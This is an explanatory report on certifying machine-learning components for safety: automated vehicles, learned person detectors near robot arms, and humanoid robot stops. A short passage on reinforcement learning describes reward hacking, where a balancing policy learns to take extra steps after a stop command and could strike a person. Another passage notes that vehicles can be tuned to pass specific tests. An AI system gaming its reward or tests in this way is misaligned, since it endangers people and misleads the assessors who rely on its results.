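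Accuracy is the easiest of the five to check, because engineers can run the same scenario in the simulator and on a track. Suppose a simulated car brakes from 50 km/h and stops 1 metre short of a dummy. On the track it stops 0.4 metres short on average, and only 0.1 metres short in the worst of ten runs. The simulator therefore overstates the gap by 0.6 metres on average and by up to 0.9 metres, so a simulated stop half a metre short doesn't show that the real car would miss the dummy. The manufacturer could correct the brake model, or count a simulated stop as a success only if it leaves more than 0.9 metres. Either way, the comparison supports only simulations at similar speeds on a similar surface, and a wet road would need its own track runs.

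Learned perception needs a separate comparison between simulation and reality, because a simulator can reproduce braking accurately and still render rain in a way that makes pedestrians easier to detect than they are in real rain. Engineers can check for this by recreating real scenes in the simulator, running the detector on both versions and comparing which pedestrians it misses.

The authority can also run its own tests, on a track or in the simulator. Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs suggests changing the starting conditions or parameters of the manufacturer's scenarios, including at and beyond the edge of the ODD. If a car stops for a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h but not for one walking at 6 km/h, the manufacturer has probably tuned it to the test. Regulators have not settled how much error is acceptable. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual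 ones in UN rules left open the credibility levels, safety margins and qualifications assessors need.

### From pass marks to safety cases

Older vehicle rules specify a test and a pass mark. In a standard brake test, for example, a passenger car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 metres. Any competent laboratory can repeat the test and will usually get the same result, and a manufacturer knows in advance what it must achieve. Sidley notes that US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective.

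Prescribed tests work for brakes because a car that stops within 70 metres on one dry track will stop in about the same distance on another. They work badly for a driving system that has to handle an open-ended range of situations. A car could pass 50 prescribed pedestrian tests and still fail to detect someone lying on the road.

Regulators moved away from fixed tests gradually. The UN's earlier rule for automated lane keeping combined tests with an audit. According to the text reproduced by MarkLines, it allowed the system only on roads with a physical barrier separating opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists, at first up to 60 km/h. The EU's 2022 rule for fully automated vehicles, on EUR-Lex, kept performance requirements and tests but added a requirement for documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

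The closest model for the new approach is UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020. Its main author was Koopman, who later criticised Cruise's hazard analysis. The standard requires a safety case, and lists many hazards, design faults and gaps in evidence that the case must either address or give a reason for setting aside. Someone independent of the developers must assess the case. UL 4600 sets no pass marks and does not prescribe how to build the vehicle.

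UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case are still true. If one claim is that a car misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, the company has to look for missed pedestrians in service and treat a higher rate as a fault in the argument, even if nobody has been hurt. The UN rules would give legal force to a similar combination of safety case, outside scrutiny and monitoring. Under both, a safety case can be complete and well organised and still allow too much risk.

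### What must be checked again after retraining?

A safety case describes a particular version of the software. Under type approval, a manufacturer generally has to tell the authority about a change to an approved vehicle, and the authority decides whether to extend the approval or ask for more tests. This process suits a change such as a new brake disc, but a company that retrains its networks every few weeks would constantly be waiting for the authority unless it had a rule for deciding which changes matter.

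The UN has not written that rule for AI. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists "system updates and thresholds" among the work for a second phase, with draft proposals due by January 2029. In October the Netherlands suggested auditing how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, so that new models would not each need approval. This would save a lot of work, but it relies heavily on the process, and SMIRK had flaws even though its process was complete.

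Dynamic safety cases, the ARC-2 proposal and the plans used by the US medical regulator give more specific answers. A hypothetical robotaxi shows how they differ. Its operator finds that the pedestrian detector often misses people under open umbrellas, so it adds thousands of umbrella pictures to the training data and retrains the network. The safety case allows the detector to miss people in at most 0.5 per cent of encounters in any group. The operator tests the old and retrained networks on the same 200,000 encounters.

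| Pedestrians | Encounters | Missed before retraining | Missed after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| With umbrellas | 5,000 | 100 (2.0%) | 10 (0.2%) |
| In wheelchairs | 3,000 | 6 (0.2%) | 36 (1.2%) |
| All others | 192,000 | 94 (0.05%) | 94 (0.05%) |
| Total | 200,000 | 200 (0.10%) | 140 (0.07%) |

The new version is better overall and no longer has the umbrella problem, but it misses six times as many wheelchair users as the old version. An operator who repeated only the umbrella tests would not discover this and would release the new version.

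A dynamic safety case links every claim to its evidence, and every piece of evidence to the version of the software that produced it. It also takes in data from the vehicles in use. In this example, the safety case would first have used those data to mark the 0.5 per cent claim as false for umbrellas. It would then have flagged all the evidence that depended on the old network when the new one was installed.

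| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Brake tests and hardware failure rates | Still valid |
| Hazard analysis | Still valid, but needs an entry for umbrellas |
| Processing time per image | Quick check |
| Detection rates for every group | Repeat in full |
| Out-of-distribution detector | Retrain or reset, then test again |
| Simulated encounters with the whole car | Repeat, because the planning software will receive different errors |
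| Track tests | Repeat a sample |
| Crash record | Evidence about earlier versions only |

The links show which evidence is out of date only if someone has recorded them correctly, and they do not determine how many track tests are enough. Live data can also miss failures, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian but passes safely may record nothing unusual. The operator would have to check samples of the data with another sensor or a human reviewer.

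The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes and the method for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If a later change stays within the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.

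For the robotaxi, such a plan might allow new training images from the same cameras and cities, provided that the ODD doesn't change and every group stays within 0.5 per cent. The retrained network fails this test because of the wheelchair users, so the operator can't release it. The operator might add pictures of wheelchair users and train a third version, but if it studied the failed test images to find a fix, it would need new images for the next test. A version that passed could go straight into the cars. If the operator also wanted to start driving in snow, it would have to apply again.

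ARC-2 treats compliance as a distance. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, define a region B that contains all the behaviour a certifier has accepted, and write the system's state at time t as S(t). The measure is

Δ(t) = inf ‖S(t) − b‖ over all b in B

or the distance from the current state to the nearest accepted one. It is zero inside the region, and a distance above an agreed tolerance triggers a response. If the system has changed, the response might be to restrict what it may do and evaluate it again. If its surroundings have changed, the certificate no longer describes the place where it works, so the operator has to recertify it or revise the ODD.

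The rise in missed wheelchair users would take the robotaxi outside its region and trigger a new evaluation, whose tests would have to include any failure already confirmed. Better results with umbrellas would not entitle the operator to drive in heavier rain, because Eide and Holt require human review before a system gets wider permission. Restrictions follow automatically. They concede that nobody can calculate Δ as a single number. It would be a set of separate measurements, and they have no tested thresholds for any of them, so for now assessors can use ARC-2 to organise the decision but not to make it.

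The FDA's approach is the most practical of these for routine retraining, because it fixes the limits before anyone has seen the results. Under an approved plan, SMIRK's team would have had to explain to the regulator why it tested one limit at a looser value. A dynamic safety case would complement the plan by identifying which evidence needs renewing. If the operator had never counted wheelchair users as a group, neither would protect them, and ARC-2 would not register a change either.

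### Can authorities judge a safety case?

An authority that is used to measuring stopping distances will have to assess training data, simulators and statistical arguments, often with less expertise than the company that produced them. The rules on competence apply only to the authority that grants an approval, as the UK's representative explained when Switzerland asked. Countries that accept the approval rely on that authority's judgement. Suppliers could also withhold information, according to a British paper on approving driving systems separately from vehicles. Japan has raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of these concerns, people can see little of how such a model decides, and they may struggle to reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of a crash.

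An assessor can refute a claim about a neural network without understanding its weights. The authority can demand demonstrations, order more tests and vary the manufacturer's scenarios. These checks should expose common weaknesses, but for rare failures the authority still depends on the manufacturer's data and on its own ability to judge that data.

Critics can also fairly object that "unreasonable" has no definition an engineer could test. Britain's law commissions faced this problem when they compared three possible standards, listed in a report on the Scottish Law Commission website: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. The UN chose the first. Under draft guidance, manufacturers should explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, so two companies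 could reach different answers. Waymo's crash figures would not show whether its cars meet this standard, because they compare the cars with average drivers.

A single numerical limit on deaths would look stricter than it was, because road tests cannot show that a vehicle meets such a limit before it goes on sale. But the lack of a number in the regulation doesn't justify leaving numbers out of the safety case. Authorities could require each manufacturer to state its own limits, derive them from a tolerable number of injuries, and fix them before testing begins. They could then compare manufacturers and at least see which limits were weak.

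Vague wording matters more when one country's approval counts in others, because a manufacturer can apply to the most lenient authority. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to the earlier EU rule on the grounds that an audit is not enough to show that a car will follow another country's traffic rules. It wanted tests on that country's roads and a check that the car recognises when it has crossed a border. The UK has also found faults in the new UN text, including undefined terms and requirements with no matching method of assessment.

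Supporters reply that separate national rules would differ even more. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), expects the common rules to prevent the fragmentation that has caused confusion and extra work for developers. WP.29's working group has set up a workshop where authorities can compare their interpretations. It is also preparing a guidance document, which could be adopted in March 2027 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation No. 185 could take effect about two months before that, so the first authorities to receive applications may have to decide what counts as unreasonable risk without agreed guidance.

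## Machine learning that detects people near industrial robots

The UN rules let each vehicle manufacturer argue for its own limits, whereas factory robots have to meet numerical limits. A function that stops a robot arm when someone comes near often needs performance level d (PL d), which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Some manufacturers want a learned detector to trigger the stop because it can tell people from pallets and vehicles. Engineers disagree about how to compare the detector's mistakes with the PL d limit.

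### Speed and separation monitoring

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the complete cell. The second part includes speed and separation monitoring, which lets an arm keep moving near a person as long as it can stop before they touch. The minimum distance between them is how far they could move towards each other before the arm stops, plus a margin for errors in measuring their positions.

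Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres a second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.4 seconds to brake to a stop. The person covers 0.8 metres and the arm covers 0.3, so they must be at least 1.1 metres apart, plus the margin, when the system begins to react. If the arm has already slowed to 0.25 metres a second and can brake to a stop in 0.1 seconds, about 0.36 metres plus the margin is enough. The system therefore slows the arm as someone approaches and stops it only if they come very close.

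According to *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the distances in ISO 10218-2 are minimums that engineers have to increase to suit their sensors and risk analysis. Slower detectors require larger distances. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that its camera system typically takes 66 milliseconds to process an image, during which a person walks another 10 cm. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) points out that cautious assumptions about human movement make the arm halt unnecessarily.

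### Why conventional sensors pass

A light curtain stops the arm when something interrupts one of its beams, and a laser scanner stops it when something inside its field reflects the laser. Neither has to recognise a person, and both detect a leg, a crouching body or a pallet in much the same way. A few test objects can therefore represent all of them, as long as some have dark surfaces that reflect little light.

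Certificates for such sensors separate hardware failures from design errors. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) for an ultrasonic sensor lists hardware failure rates and separately confirms that the manufacturer's design process met the requirements for avoiding systematic errors. A certificate published by Leuze gives a radar sensor a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD) of 1.56 × 10⁻⁸, or one dangerous failure in about 64 million hours, and rates its detection performance under a different specification.

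Cameras can pass in the same way if they only measure whether a space is occupied. Industrie Online's *SafetyEYE security camera system* describes a camera system that reports any object entering a defined space and is suitable for uses up to PL d. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that SR-1, a 3D vision system for speed and separation monitoring, reached PL d with a PFHD of 1.73 × 10⁻⁷. According to Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026), SR-1 stops the arm if "someone or something" gets too close, so it does not seem to need to recognise a person.

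Even a drop of water on a laser barrier can stop a robot unnecessarily, according to the Czech trade paper Technický týdeník. A learned detector avoids such stops by ignoring some objects, but if it ignores a person, that person is in danger.

### One miss in 10,000

If a learned detector misses one approach in 10,000 and workers approach the arm ten times an hour, it makes 10 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻³ dangerous errors an hour, or one every 1,000 hours. That is 1,000 times the upper limit for PL d, which is 10⁻⁶ an hour, even without counting hardware failures.

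*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) derives an acceptable error probability from the hourly limit, using a method from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people. At ten approaches an hour, the detector could miss only one in ten million. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need about 30 million independent approaches without a miss, which would take more than 300 years at that rate.

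### Is the comparison proper?

The main objection is that engineers defined PFHD for hardware failures. The radar's figure covers faults in its circuits but not cases where a working radar fails to detect a person. Comparing a learned detector's misses with that figure therefore applies a standard that the radar did not have to meet. On this view, the requirements for sensing performance should cover misses, and PFHD should cover only hardware failures in the camera and the computer.

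A related objection is that misses are not random. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) models them as random failures, but acknowledges that the network is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer for the same image.

Supporters of the comparison can reply that the images a network receives vary by chance. Nobody knows who will walk in next or what they will be carrying, so a fixed network still has a probability of failing on the next approach. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that if engineers weight each error by how often its input occurs in use, the total is equivalent to the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. Braband and Schäbe use similar reasoning when they propose counting a network's errors toward the limit on random failures.

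The comparison is useful as a check on risk, because an arm that fails to stop does the same harm whether a relay or a neural network caused the failure. If the risk assessment tolerates one such failure in a million hours, a detector that causes one every thousand hours is not good enough. But a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour would not establish PL d, because the overall rate could be that low even if the detector nearly always missed a particular group of people.

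An experiment at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems shows how much depends on whether a detector's misses are independent. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) tested a detector meant to stop a robot arm for people but not for automated vehicles. It missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, about 25 per cent, in a test set that deliberately included difficult cases. The target was PL b, which limits dangerous failures to 10⁻⁵ per hour.

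They calculated that combining nine consecutive images would meet the target, because 0.2518⁹ is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. But this is the probability of missing a person in all nine images, whereas the limit is a rate per hour. With ten approaches an hour, the rate would be 4 × 10⁻⁵, and the system would need 11 images to meet the limit. Capturing them at 25 images a second takes 0.44 seconds, in which a person walks 0.7 metres.

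The calculation also works only if the misses are independent, as Kurzidem and colleagues stress. Their detector had trouble with people who were partly hidden, in unusual poses or in unexpected clothing. Someone bending down to tie a shoe, for example, looks much the same in all 11 images. If the detector missed a person in every image on one approach in 1,000, it would fail once every 100 hours, however many images it combined.

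As a fallback, the team added conventional software that detects motion. It can detect a person whom the network fails to recognise, but not one who is standing still. It also reacts to the vehicles that the arm is supposed to ignore, so the system still needs a way to identify harmless movements.

### A bound below the PL d limit

Thumm and colleagues tried to calculate a failure rate that allows for repeated errors. Their system uses cameras to locate 13 points on a person's body and predicts where each will be over the next 0.4 seconds. Using a technique called conformal prediction, the team measured the prediction errors on recordings it had kept out of training, then made the predicted region for each point large enough to contain it 99.99 per cent of the time. The robot arm carries out a movement only if it could still stop without entering those regions.

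The team then multiplied three numbers:

- The system checks for a collision 900,000 times an hour.
- The probability that part of the body leaves its predicted region is at most 1.3 per cent. The team counted overlapping recordings as fewer samples, because they show almost the same movement.
- The probability that such an error leads to contact is at most about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. The team estimated this by placing the failed predictions at random around a simulated arm 265 billion times, which produced four contacts.

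The product is 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, just below the limit for PL d, and the team reports it with 99.999 per cent confidence. Without the conformal step, which calibrates the regions, the figure would have been 1.6 × 10⁻², about 17,000 times higher.

That confidence applies only to the test conditions. All the test movements came from one person, so they show little about how well the system handles other bodies, clothes or habits. The simulated person was in the arm's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour, and staying there ten times as long would raise the figure roughly tenfold. The calculation counts only errors that end in contact, whereas a conventional PFHD counts every failure that leaves the arm moving when it should stop. This arguably counts low exposure twice, because engineers already consider how often people are near the arm when they choose the performance level.

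Thumm and colleagues call the result "necessary but not sufficient" for PL d. ISO 13849 also requires a suitable hardware architecture, fault detection, and protection against common-cause failures and systematic faults. Their system has a single channel, so one hardware fault could disable it.

### A certified learned detector

At least one machine-learning person detector has a functional-safety certificate. In *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), the Czech company Invanta announced that its NeuraSafe camera sensor had reached SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508, and called it the first of its kind in the world. Technický týdeník attributes the certificate to the testing organisation TÜV. According to Brno Region, the sensor is a small box with a camera and a computer that runs a neural network. NeuraSafe can slow a robot when someone enters an orange zone and stop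 it when they enter a red one.

SIL 1 corresponds to PL b or c, so the sensor would not be enough for an arm that needs PL d. Invanta says it is working on higher levels. Its announcement includes no miss rate or description of how the assessor treated misses, so the certificate does not settle the dispute over PFHD. At ten approaches an hour, applying the PL d calculation to SIL 1, whose upper limit is 10⁻⁵ per hour, would allow one miss in a million approaches.

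The best argument for using such a sensor now is that existing safeguards also fail. Technický týdeník describes workers who defeat the lock on a fence by removing one half and attaching it to the other, and workers who lock the gate with a colleague still inside. A camera that watches the whole cell could help in both cases. Used alongside the fence, it would let the manufacturer collect evidence about the detector's misses without relying on the detector alone.

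### Reliability from an operational profile

A detector's miss rate depends on where it works. In each kind of situation, the hypothetical detector below has the same miss rate in both parts of a factory, but its overall miss rate differs greatly between them.

| Person approaching | Missed | Share of approaches in assembly | Share of approaches in maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.9% | 85% |
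| Carrying a large box | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |
| Crouching | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 10% |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **1 in 83,000** | **1 in 1,000** |

These shares are an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. In assembly, one approach in 1,000 involves a crouching worker, but those approaches account for 83 per cent of the misses. If a new layout makes people crouch more often, engineers can recalculate the miss rate without repeating every test.

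Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, apply this idea to much smaller groups of inputs:

1. They divide the possible inputs into cells small enough for every input in a cell to have the same correct answer.
2. From operating data, they estimate the probability pᵢ that the next input falls in cell i.
3. They test random inputs from each cell to estimate its error rate λᵢ.
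4. They add up the weighted error rates, λ = Σ pᵢλᵢ, and calculate how uncertain the total is.

The first test of the method used points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The average error over all the cells was 0.30 per cent. Weighting each cell by how often inputs fell in it raised the average to 0.49 per cent, because the errors lay where inputs were most common.

On ordinary test data, however, the error was 1.8 per cent. If those data represented real use, as the method assumes, the two estimates should have been closer. One possible reason for the gap is that the method takes the model's most frequent answer as correct in cells that contain no labelled data. If a detector never recognised crouching people, the method could count those errors as correct answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where a model performs very badly.

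Their main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipes and gas tanks and then docks in a cage. Each camera image contains 196,608 numbers, far too many to divide into cells, so they used another network to compress each image to eight numbers. They then tested a random sample of small regions around existing images. Weighting made little difference to the estimated error rate, because the vehicle's use was spread fairly evenly over the inputs.

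The estimate covers only whether the vehicle identifies an object correctly, but the vehicle also has to locate it. The team scored the detector on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed objects and false detections. The average was 0.92 when the predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least half, but 0.57 when it had to overlap by three-quarters. For the docking cage, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.34. A vehicle that recognises the cage but misjudges its position could still hit it, so a factory system would likewise need separate limits for missing a person and for misjudging the distance to them.

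### TR 5469 and its successor

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) classifies uses of AI by usage level and technology class. The usage level depends on the AI's role and its final effect on the system, and the technology class depends on how far developers can show that the AI complies with existing functional-safety standards. The technical report gives a rough indication of the risk of each combination.

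The report covers AI inside a safety function, such as a neural network that signals the arm to stop. It also covers conventional safety functions that protect people from a machine controlled by AI, such as a laser scanner around an arm with a learned controller. AI can also help engineers design a safety function without being part of it.

How far existing standards apply to a model depends partly on whether people understand how its inputs relate to its outputs. A model of a well-understood physical process can be transparent and complete enough to meet them. No such scientific model exists for recognising a person in an image. Where developers cannot show compliance directly, TR 5469 offers a three-stage process and describes how to set acceptance criteria for each stage. This process is a sensible way to organise the work, but it does not specify how many missed detections are acceptable.

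A joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing the successor, TS 22440, according to the British standards body BSI. Part 3, on examples of application, was still a committee draft when voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Kurzidem and colleagues considered TS 22440 the most promising of the coming standards, but wrote in April 2026 that developers could not use it yet.

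### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that a third party, not just the manufacturer, must assess. Two of these cover safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machinery with such systems built in.

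The regulation does not define "self-evolving", as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning in service. This would exclude most detectors, because developers usually freeze them before installation. Intertek argues for a broader reading that includes frozen models, since their behaviour came from learning and can be just as hard to predict.

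The narrow reading fits the rule's wording better, because a frozen network will respond to the same image in the same way next year. But freezing a detector does not make it any easier to specify or trace, so the broad reading better serves the rule's purpose. Intertek sells AI assurance, so it has a commercial interest in the broad reading, but its safety argument is sound. The EU should state which reading applies, because otherwise manufacturers could treat the same kind of detector differently.

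The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems could also have applied to a learned safety component, but Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, removed machinery from their direct scope. According to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

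EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the legislators wanted to avoid overlapping rules, inconsistent interpretations and uneven enforcement. A manufacturer should not need one assessment for the detector under the AI Act and another for the complete machine. Until the new requirements arrive, manufacturers may use standards developed under the AI Act to help show conformity. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will apply throughout.

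The European Trade Union Confederation objects that this leaves workers without equivalent AI-specific protection in the meantime. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one. They attribute the change to industry lobbying and say the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. They also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking.

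A single assessment makes technical sense because whether a miss is dangerous depends on the arm's speed and stopping distance as well as on the detector. That justifies combining the rules, but it doesn't justify a gap before the new ones apply. Ståhl and Romani give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and which keeps no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The Commission could require machines to keep such records well before 2028, since manufacturers can add logging without first agreeing on an acceptable miss rate.

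## A humanoid robot for which cutting the power is unsafe

Safeguards for factory arms detect people in different ways, but they all stop the arm, usually with its power off. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. If a safety system cuts the power while the robot is walking, the robot falls, possibly onto the person the system was meant to protect.

Siemens engineers Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a conventional safety stop around a humanoid to find out which part of it an assessor could not certify. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, they call the problem the "fail-passive gap".

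### Why machines normally stop by losing power

A machine needs no working sensor or computer to stay switched off. In a typical robot arm, electricity holds the brakes open and springs close them when the power goes off. A broken wire, a crashed computer and a pressed emergency-stop button therefore all close the brakes, which hold the arm still.

IEC 60204-1, the standard for electrical equipment on machines, calls the immediate removal of power Stop Category 0. In Category 1, the machine brakes under power and loses power once it has stopped. In Category 2, the power stays on after the machine has stopped.

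A humanoid stands by constantly measuring its tilt and adjusting its joints. During part of every step, it is on one foot with its weight moving towards where the other foot will land. Without power, its knees and ankles give way. Locking the joints would not help, because the body would tip over the planted foot. Before it can stand still, the robot has to put the other foot down where it can absorb the motion. It may still fall if it brakes too hard to stop sooner.

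Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this stop to Category 1. But their robot still needs power once it is standing. That is closer to Category 2, which IEC 60204-1 does not accept for an emergency stop. A humanoid could perhaps meet Category 1 by kneeling or sitting before it loses power. That would take longer, and the robot would still need its balancing software to get down safely.

### Detection, evaluation and reaction

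The robot is a Unitree G1, which carries a one-inch cube between two workstations in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain guards the open side. The stop works in three steps:

1. **Detection:** Someone interrupts the light curtain or presses the emergency stop, and an input module passes on the signal.
2. **Evaluation:** A safety controller issues a stop demand, which remains in force until someone resets it by hand.
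3. **Reaction:** A wireless message carries the demand to software on the robot's own computer. This software tells the balancing policy, the program that decides how the legs move, to stop walking and stand.

The wireless protocol numbers each message, adds a checksum and sets a time limit. If no valid message arrives in time, the robot stops, as a robot arm does when a wire breaks.

For comparison, Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens example of a conventional emergency stop. Its last step uses two contactors, which are heavy electrical switches. If one welds shut, the other can still cut the power.

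| Step | PFHD in the conventional example | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Engineers can calculate it from the installed parts |
| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Engineers can calculate it from the installed parts |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | No established value |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | No established value |

The conventional total is one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, which meets PL e. The detection and evaluation figures are for particular devices, so the humanoid cell needs its own calculation using the same method.

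The reaction figure cannot be carried over at all. Manufacturers can measure a failure rate for contactors, but nobody has established one for the G1's balancing policy, which is proprietary. The policy could also fail with every part intact, for example on a slippery floor. The robot's computer is ordinary commercial hardware with no safety rating. Replacing it with a rated one would fix that, but would not show how often the policy lets the robot fall.

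### How far away a person must be

The time needed for each step determines how far the light curtain must be from the robot.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms | Specified in the data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Configured |
| Safety controller evaluates it | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| Wireless message arrives | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms | Delay measured, limit configured |
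| Robot's software receives it | 5–20 ms | Measured |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms | Measured |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds. That matches the sum of the highest values only if the wireless message takes 39 ms. The protocol allows up to 192 ms before it forces a stop, which would raise the total to 1.27 seconds.

ISO 13855 sets the minimum separation as S = K·T + C, where K is the speed of an approaching person, assumed to be 1.6 metres a second, T is the total stopping time and C allows for how far someone can reach through the curtain before it reacts. For a curtain that detects objects 30 mm thick, C is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm. The paper gives no final distance, but the formula gives about 1.9 metres for a stopping time of 1.1 seconds and about 2.2 metres for 1.27 seconds.

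The robot may also be walking towards the curtain. At half a metre a second, this could add as much as 0.6 metres, bringing the total to 2.8 metres in a cell only 3 metres long. The curtain would have to stand well outside the cell, or the robot would have to stay away from the open side.

The robot may also take more than one second to stop, because the time depends on where it is in its step. Ding and colleagues have not yet published the full stopping-distance results. They cut the wireless link in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable standstill in all 12 trials, after 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This shows that the stop works, but 12 successes are compatible with a fall in up to 22 per cent of stops, at 95 per cent confidence. If people triggered the stop ten times an hour, PL d would allow fewer than one failure in ten million stops.

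### How a robot learns to balance

Developers commonly train walking policies by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Many times a second, the policy reads the robot's state, such as its joint angles, tilt and commanded speed, and chooses a movement for each joint. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected value of the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a penalty for falling two seconds from now counts for 37 per cent of its full value (0.99¹⁰⁰).

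A simple reward might give the robot a point for every time step it stays upright and deduct points for missing the commanded speed and 100 points for a fall. The policy can score well in ways its developers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the reward ignores stopping distance, the robot might learn to take three extra steps after a stop command because they help it balance, and those steps could bring it into contact with a person.

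### AMLAS for reinforcement learning

AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK's safety case, assumes that developers train on labelled data. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it into AMLAS-RL, for components trained by reward.

Safety requirements now have to cover sequences of actions, because a single joint movement is rarely safe or unsafe by itself. Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three data sets. The simulator supplies the training experience, so developers have to justify it as they would data. They must show that its physics is accurate, that its sensor readings resemble real ones, and that it covers the conditions of use.

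The training plan also has to make the policy explore enough situations. For the G1, that would mean giving stop commands at every point in a step, with and without a load, and on floors with different grip. If training covered only stops with both feet down, the policy could have an excellent average reward and the robot could still fall in service.

Developers record the reward function and the reasons for it, but a high reward does not count as proof of safety. A separate team writes the verification plan, hides it from the developers, and uses its own measures to look for failures.

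Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle that drives to a goal past an obstacle and eight unsafe zones. The reward is based on progress towards the goal, minus 0.1 for each time step in a zone and 10 for a collision. The penalty for a collision therefore equals the penalty for 100 time steps in the zones, a safety judgement that a reviewer should question. To encourage exploration, training runs could last 500 steps, twice as long as the vehicle's energy would last in use.

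| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Collisions | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The tests near the obstacle revealed a weakness that random tests had missed, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the planning stage. The passing results are also uncertain. Missions took 15.5 steps on average, but the limit of 20 applies to every mission, and many could have exceeded it. With 1,000 trials, the success rate of 60.2 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true rate could be below 60.

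The verification team also checked a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle. The published formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and for a collision. The results suggest this is only a misprint, but reviewers of formal requirements have to look for this kind of mistake.

The example leaves out the hardest problem for a humanoid, because Imrie and colleagues assume that the simulator models the vehicle perfectly. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot.

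### Control barrier functions

Engineers can also put a filter between the policy and the robot. The filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible, whereas runtime assurance switches to a backup.

A control barrier function, h, measures the safety margin in the robot's current state. It is positive when the robot has room to spare and zero at the edge of safety. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

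dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The margin can shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and at zero it cannot shrink at all. If h starts at h₀, it never falls below h₀e^(−αt), which is always positive. When the policy's command breaks the rule, the filter calculates the nearest command that satisfies it, as *CBF-RL* (2025) explains.

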